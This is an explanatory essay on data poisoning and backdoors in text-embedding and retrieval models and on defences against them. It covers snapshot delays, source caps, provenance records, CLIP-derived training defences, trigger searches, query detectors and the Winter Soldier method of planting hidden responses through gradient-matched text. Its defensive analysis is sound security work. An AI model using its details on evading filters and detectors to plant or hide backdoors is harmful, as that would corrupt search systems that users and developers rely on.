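Frontrunning poisoning needs a different defence, because the bad edit is already in place when the snapshot copies the article. Wikimedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a given article would be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, about a tenth of that window, so Carlini and colleagues estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles from a short-lived edit. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't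 use other accounts to restore the edit.

The other option is to copy the articles, wait, and then publish the copy with any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the review time from five minutes to a day would cut the share of bad edits that editors miss from 50% to 10%. Only trusted editors' changes can be applied, because an attacker could otherwise delete good text during the wait.

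Wikimedia doesn't appear to have adopted either measure. Random order would no longer help if its new system gives all articles the same cut-off, but a delay still would. Developers could also create their own delay by taking an old dump and dropping any passage that editors had removed by a later one. Their data would be less recent, but that probably matters little for teaching a model which texts belong together. Neither form of delay would do much against a correct passage with an odd word in it.

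### Caps, agreement and records of origin

When developers turn text into pairs, they could limit how many come from one author, domain or discussion thread. With a cap of five pairs per account, an attacker who needs 3,000 forum pairs would have to run at least 600 accounts, which is possible but gives moderators more to notice. Limits on papers could be even more effective. A cap of three pairs per paper would cut what one arXiv submitter could supply in a year from about 1,500 pairs to 72.

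Capping the data taken from each domain would also make it more expensive to poison a dataset by buying expired domains. An attacker could control about 41,000 LAION-400M images for $60 a year because a few cheap domains hosted that many. With a cap of 100 images per domain, controlling the same number would take at least 410 domains, or $4,100 a year at $10 each.

Capping the number of text pairs from each author or site also removes honest text from prolific experts and large, well-moderated sites, while pages from thousands of small sites stay in. Developers might do better to set looser caps for sources with strong moderation. No one seems to have tested how caps affect either poisoning or the quality of a text embedder, though a developer could measure the effect on quality with an ordinary training run.

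Requiring agreement between independent sites is harder for text pairs than for captioned images. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but they leave testing to others. Most forum replies appear under one post on one site, so this rule would discard nearly all of them. A looser rule might work better. If a rare word in questions is always paired with the same kind of passage, the rule would require that link to also appear in pairs from unrelated authors and sites. Developers could count such links before training. However, new product names would fail this test even without poisoning, and an attacker with many accounts could fake agreement.

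Both caps and agreement depend on provenance records, which show where each pair came from. A useful record would include the web address, the author's account, the collection date, the archive version and the filters that the pair passed. Without the account name, a developer can't count pairs per author. Records also help after an attack. If volunteers report false entries in one release of a Stack Exchange archive, a developer can use the records to find the affected pairs and retrain without those pairs.

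Government guidance already recommends some of this. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance in *AI Data Security* and wrote it with the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists provenance checks, digital signatures and source authentication among the measures for outside datasets. BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI* adds hash checks, regular re-scraping by curators, and certification by those who supply data and models. These measures can show who supplied a dataset and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether a stranger's forum reply in it was honest.

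Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs of each dataset's web addresses, captions and hashes, modelled on the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. Anyone who downloaded a dataset could then check that they had received the same data as everyone else. This would protect against a dishonest or hacked maintainer, but not against poisoned text from an outsider that the maintainer collected in good faith.

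Filtering out unusual text is easier, but it misses poison that reads like ordinary text. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoned examples for fine-tuning language models had lower perplexity (were more predictable) than clean ones on all three tasks. A filter that removed the least predictable text, while losing fewer than 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two. Ranking examples by how badly the model had learned them also failed, because the model had learned the poisoned ones especially well.

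### Breaking the association during training

Three defences for image-caption models are meant to stop a planted pair from having its intended effect even if it gets through the filters. RoCLIP, designed by Yang and colleagues, breaks up the pairs. During some passes through the data, it trains the model to match each picture with the most similar caption in a large, changing pool instead of the picture's own caption. A picture of a deer with a planted caption about trucks will usually get a caption about deer, or at least not one about trucks. A correctly captioned picture of a deer will also usually get a caption about deer, so swapping its caption does little harm to training.

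In its developers' tests, RoCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single pictures from 93.75% to 12.5%, and of backdoor attacks to zero. With more frequent matching, it kept the success rate at 12.5% even when 1% of the data was poisoned, but the model did worse on some tasks. The developers later acknowledged that RoCLIP can considerably reduce a model's performance.

Yang and colleagues' next method, SafeCLIP, begins with the slow warm-up that kept almost all poisoned pairs out of a "safe" set. It then trains the model to match images with captions only in the safe set, which grows during training. On the remaining data, it compares images only with images and captions only with captions, so the model can't learn to match a picture with its planted caption. The success rate fell from 93.75% to zero for attacks on single pictures and from up to 100% to zero for backdoors, without the loss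 of performance that RoCLIP can cause. The poison made up at most 0.05% of the data for single pictures and 0.15% for backdoors.

*CleanCLIP* repairs a model after it has learned a backdoor. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned poisoned models on 100,000 clean pairs, using the usual loss that matches images with captions and a second loss that pulls each image and each caption towards a slightly altered copy of itself. The second loss teaches the model to embed an image according to its own content, which weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's captions.

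The table shows how often each attack worked. The last column gives the results when the researchers used the same two losses during the original training, with the poison still in the data.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning with the usual loss | CleanCLIP | Both losses during poisoned pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 10.5% | 90.7% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 99.5% | 99.0% | 9.8% | 99.2% |
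| Slight warping of the image | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.1% | 88.4% |
| Visible patch, with correct captions | 83.6% | 70.1% | 11.1% | 0.01% |

The repair barely changed the model's accuracy on normal images. It also cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17% on a CLIP model that the researchers had poisoned by fine-tuning after its original training on 400 million pairs. But the repair needs a good supply of clean data. With only 10,000 clean pairs, the visible-patch attack still worked 53% of the time.

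Bansal and colleagues also adapted a method for finding poisoned examples during training. It found 65% of the planted pairs that used a visible patch and 54% of those with a faint pattern. When the planted images kept their correct captions, it found only 3 of 1,500. Correctly captioned images with a trigger are therefore hard to detect this way, as they are with the consistency filter.

Later work found all three defences insufficient against newer attacks, including Yao and colleagues' attack with poisoned captions.

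### What a text version would need

RoCLIP would probably harm a text embedder more than it harms CLIP. A model can learn to recognise a deer from any caption about deer, but a search model has to distinguish the passage that answers a question from others on the same subject. The similar passage that RoCLIP takes from a pool will often be one of those others. RoCLIP also alternates between different kinds of training from one pass through the data to the next, and text embedders make very few passes. Developers would have to alternate between batches instead, and the ordinary batches would still contain planted pairs.

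SafeCLIP's idea seems easier to adapt. A developer could first train the network on single texts, teaching it to give two altered copies of the same text similar embeddings, without using the web's pairing of posts with replies. Because many text embedders use one network for both sides of a pair, this network could already compare a question with an answer, and the developer could then use it for the top-two test. It can't have learned that a certain question goes with an unrelated passage, because it has never trained on the pair.

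But this filter would be weaker at recognising good matches. It would probably depend heavily on shared words, so it might discard many of the correct but differently worded pairs that make embedding models useful. It could also keep mismatched pairs with the same rare trigger in both texts, since the trigger would make the texts more similar.

Experiments on E5 suggest that ordinary fine-tuning won't remove a backdoor. After Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored retriever for five passes on 27,500 clean examples, the system's F1 on multi-step questions was 55.5 without the trigger and 25.5 with it, almost the same gap as before. Neither training for up to 30 passes nor deleting the smallest 30% of the model's weights before fine-tuning consistently helped.

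This test is harder than most attacks by outsiders would be, because the attackers trained the model themselves and poisoned 9% of the data. Still, the result resembles the second column of the CleanCLIP table, where fine-tuning with the usual loss left image backdoors almost intact. Adding CleanCLIP's second loss would be an obvious next test for text. The altered copies would need some care, because deleting or replacing words at random can change a question's meaning. Clean data would also contain few examples of a rare trigger, so the repair would have to generalise to it from other text.

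### Testing the finished model

Normal benchmark scores are weak evidence that a model is clean, because benchmark queries rarely contain the backdoor's trigger. In Xu and colleagues' main attack, the backdoor changed F1 on clean questions by no more than 1.9 points in either direction. Li and colleagues' backdoored code retriever did slightly better than the clean one on normal queries, scoring 0.669 instead of 0.614 on a measure of how high the first correct result ranks. Some backdoors do affect scores, though. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 backdoored language models, includes some whose scores on truthfulness tests changed a lot.

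A developer could search for the trigger directly. For a classifier, software looks for a short pattern that makes the model assign almost any input to the same class. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a series of detection contests, says that such methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. They work best when the trigger is small and always the same, and work poorly when several triggers lead to one target. They can also require a lot of computing.

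Longer triggers are also harder to find. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several existing methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from some language models but did much worse with the phrase "Tell me seriously". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) reports that most earlier detectors for language models need examples of models known to be clean, which a developer worried about shared web data may not have.

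An embedding model has no fixed classes, so the search needs a different goal. *InverTune* (2025), which adapts trigger search to CLIP, gives this as the reason that methods for classifiers don't carry over directly. For a text embedder, a developer could look for a word that moves the embeddings of unrelated queries close together when added to them. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, like BERT's, adding each token to 200 queries would mean embedding 6 million short texts. This would take little compute compared with E5's pretraining, which processed about 1.3 billion texts. Testing every pair of tokens would require embedding 180 billion texts, far more than the whole training run.

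Many ordinary words would also show up in this search, since adding "recipe" to a query, for example, should move its embedding towards cooking. The developer could compare the results with those of an unrelated embedder and examine only the words that behave differently. The method wouldn't detect poisoning that ties one query to one text, and it would probably miss a loose trigger such as bad grammar.

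Other detectors examine queries or their vectors. Xu and colleagues tested seven detectors on backdoored retrievers, using 1,000 questions, 30 of which naturally contained the trigger. In the table, 0 means the detector separated triggered questions from clean ones no better than chance, and 50 means it separated them perfectly.

| Detector | How it works | Backdoor that returns irrelevant passages | Backdoor that returns one chosen document |
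|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Finds vectors that stand out from the rest | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| TopK Instability | Changes the query and compares the top results | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation Clustering | Sorts vectors into groups | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO | Searches for a trigger | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a trigger | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| STRIP | Changes the query | 20.6 | 22.3 |
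| RAP | Changes the query | 11.4 | 6.3 |

These results are encouraging for several of the methods, though a detector can also score well on this measure by consistently rating triggered questions as more normal than clean ones. An attacker can weaken these signals with further training, but that requires control of the model, which someone who only writes web text doesn't have.

In practice, the trigger would probably be much rarer than 3% of queries. If it appeared in one query in a million and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean queries, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. The methods also work better on some attacks than on others. When Li and colleagues looked for planted code snippets, Spectral Signatures found at most 15% of the snippets from two earlier attacks and none from their own attack. Activation Clustering found 55% to 75% of the snippets from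 their attack, but that result is hard to judge without knowing how many clean snippets it also flagged.

They also tried KillBadCode, which looks for unusual tokens. It removed 55% to 70% of their planted snippets, but apparently by luck, because it never flagged the triggers and it flagged exactly the same tokens in an unpoisoned collection.

### When the target text isn't in the data

If a test turns up a strange result, a developer can look for the pairs responsible by searching the training data for the suspected trigger or for the text that the model returns. This should work for the simple attacks on image captions, where "zx" appears in every planted caption, but it can fail against a more sophisticated attack.

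In *Winter Soldier*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response, though neither appeared in the training data. They wanted to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data. They computed the gradient (the direction in which training changes a model's parameters) that the secret prompt and response would produce, then searched for other text whose gradient pointed in nearly the same direction. Training on this other text moved the model towards the secret response.

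The planted text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. A random token would be among them about 0.04% of the time. For the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of matching so well by chance was about 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't change significantly.

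The text planted in *Winter Soldier* looked like gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality. The researchers also needed the victim model's tokenizer and a similar model of their own to compute the gradients. Applying the method to an embedder would be harder, because a pair's gradient depends on the other pairs in its batch, which an outsider can't choose. The paper therefore doesn't show that anyone could do this to E5, though it does mean that a developer who searches 270 million pairs for a suspicious text and finds nothing hasn't ruled out poisoning.

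Gradients might also help the defender. A developer could compute the gradient for the suspicious query and result, then look for training pairs with similar gradients, whatever words they contain. This would take roughly another pass through the data, and the finished model's gradients may differ from those during training. The developer could also retrain the model without one source at a time. If the strange result disappears when Reddit is left out, the developer could search the Reddit pairs for the poison. Each run of E5's largest model takes about 3,000 GPU-hours, so leaving out each of its six main sources in turn would take about 18,000. A smaller model would take less compute, but might not learn the same backdoor.

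### What developers and users can do

Developers have the better options because they can examine and change the pairs. They can use text that moderators have had months to review, keep provenance records and cap the number of pairs from each source. They can run the consistency filter with a model that wasn't trained on the same archive. Before release, they can search for one-token triggers, which takes little compute. Publishing the pairs, as Nomic Embed's developers did, lets outsiders look for problems that the developer missed. It also shows attackers which sources the developer uses, but they can often guess these.

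A company that downloads a finished embedder usually can't see the text pairs it was trained on. It can check the file's hash, which confirms that the download wasn't tampered with but not that the training data was clean. It can also ask the supplier which web sources were used, when they were collected and how they were filtered. A large customer may get answers that aren't public. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) names data poisoning as a risk that sets AI apart from other software, but the code is voluntary.

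Letting only trusted staff add to the search corpus would stop the attacks that need a planted document, but not those that promote text already in it.

Users can also avoid relying on a single embedder. BM25, the keyword formula, doesn't learn from text pairs, so poisoned pairs can't affect it. If an embedder ranked a film review first for a question about Python, a system that combined its rankings with BM25's would give the review less weight. A second embedder could also help, though it would require storing another index, and the two should have separate origins. Arctic Embed and E5 would be a poor choice, since some Arctic models started from E5.

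For sensitive searches, a user can remove one word at a time from a query and see whether the results change completely. This test requires no access to the model's weights and resembles TopK Instability, which did well in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Removing a rare but important word, such as the name of a drug, will also change the results, so someone has to judge whether each change makes sense. If the attack targets one exact query, removing any word might restore normal results. For a short list of its most important questions, a company can compare the answers from several unrelated search systems and have a person read the documents on which they disagree.
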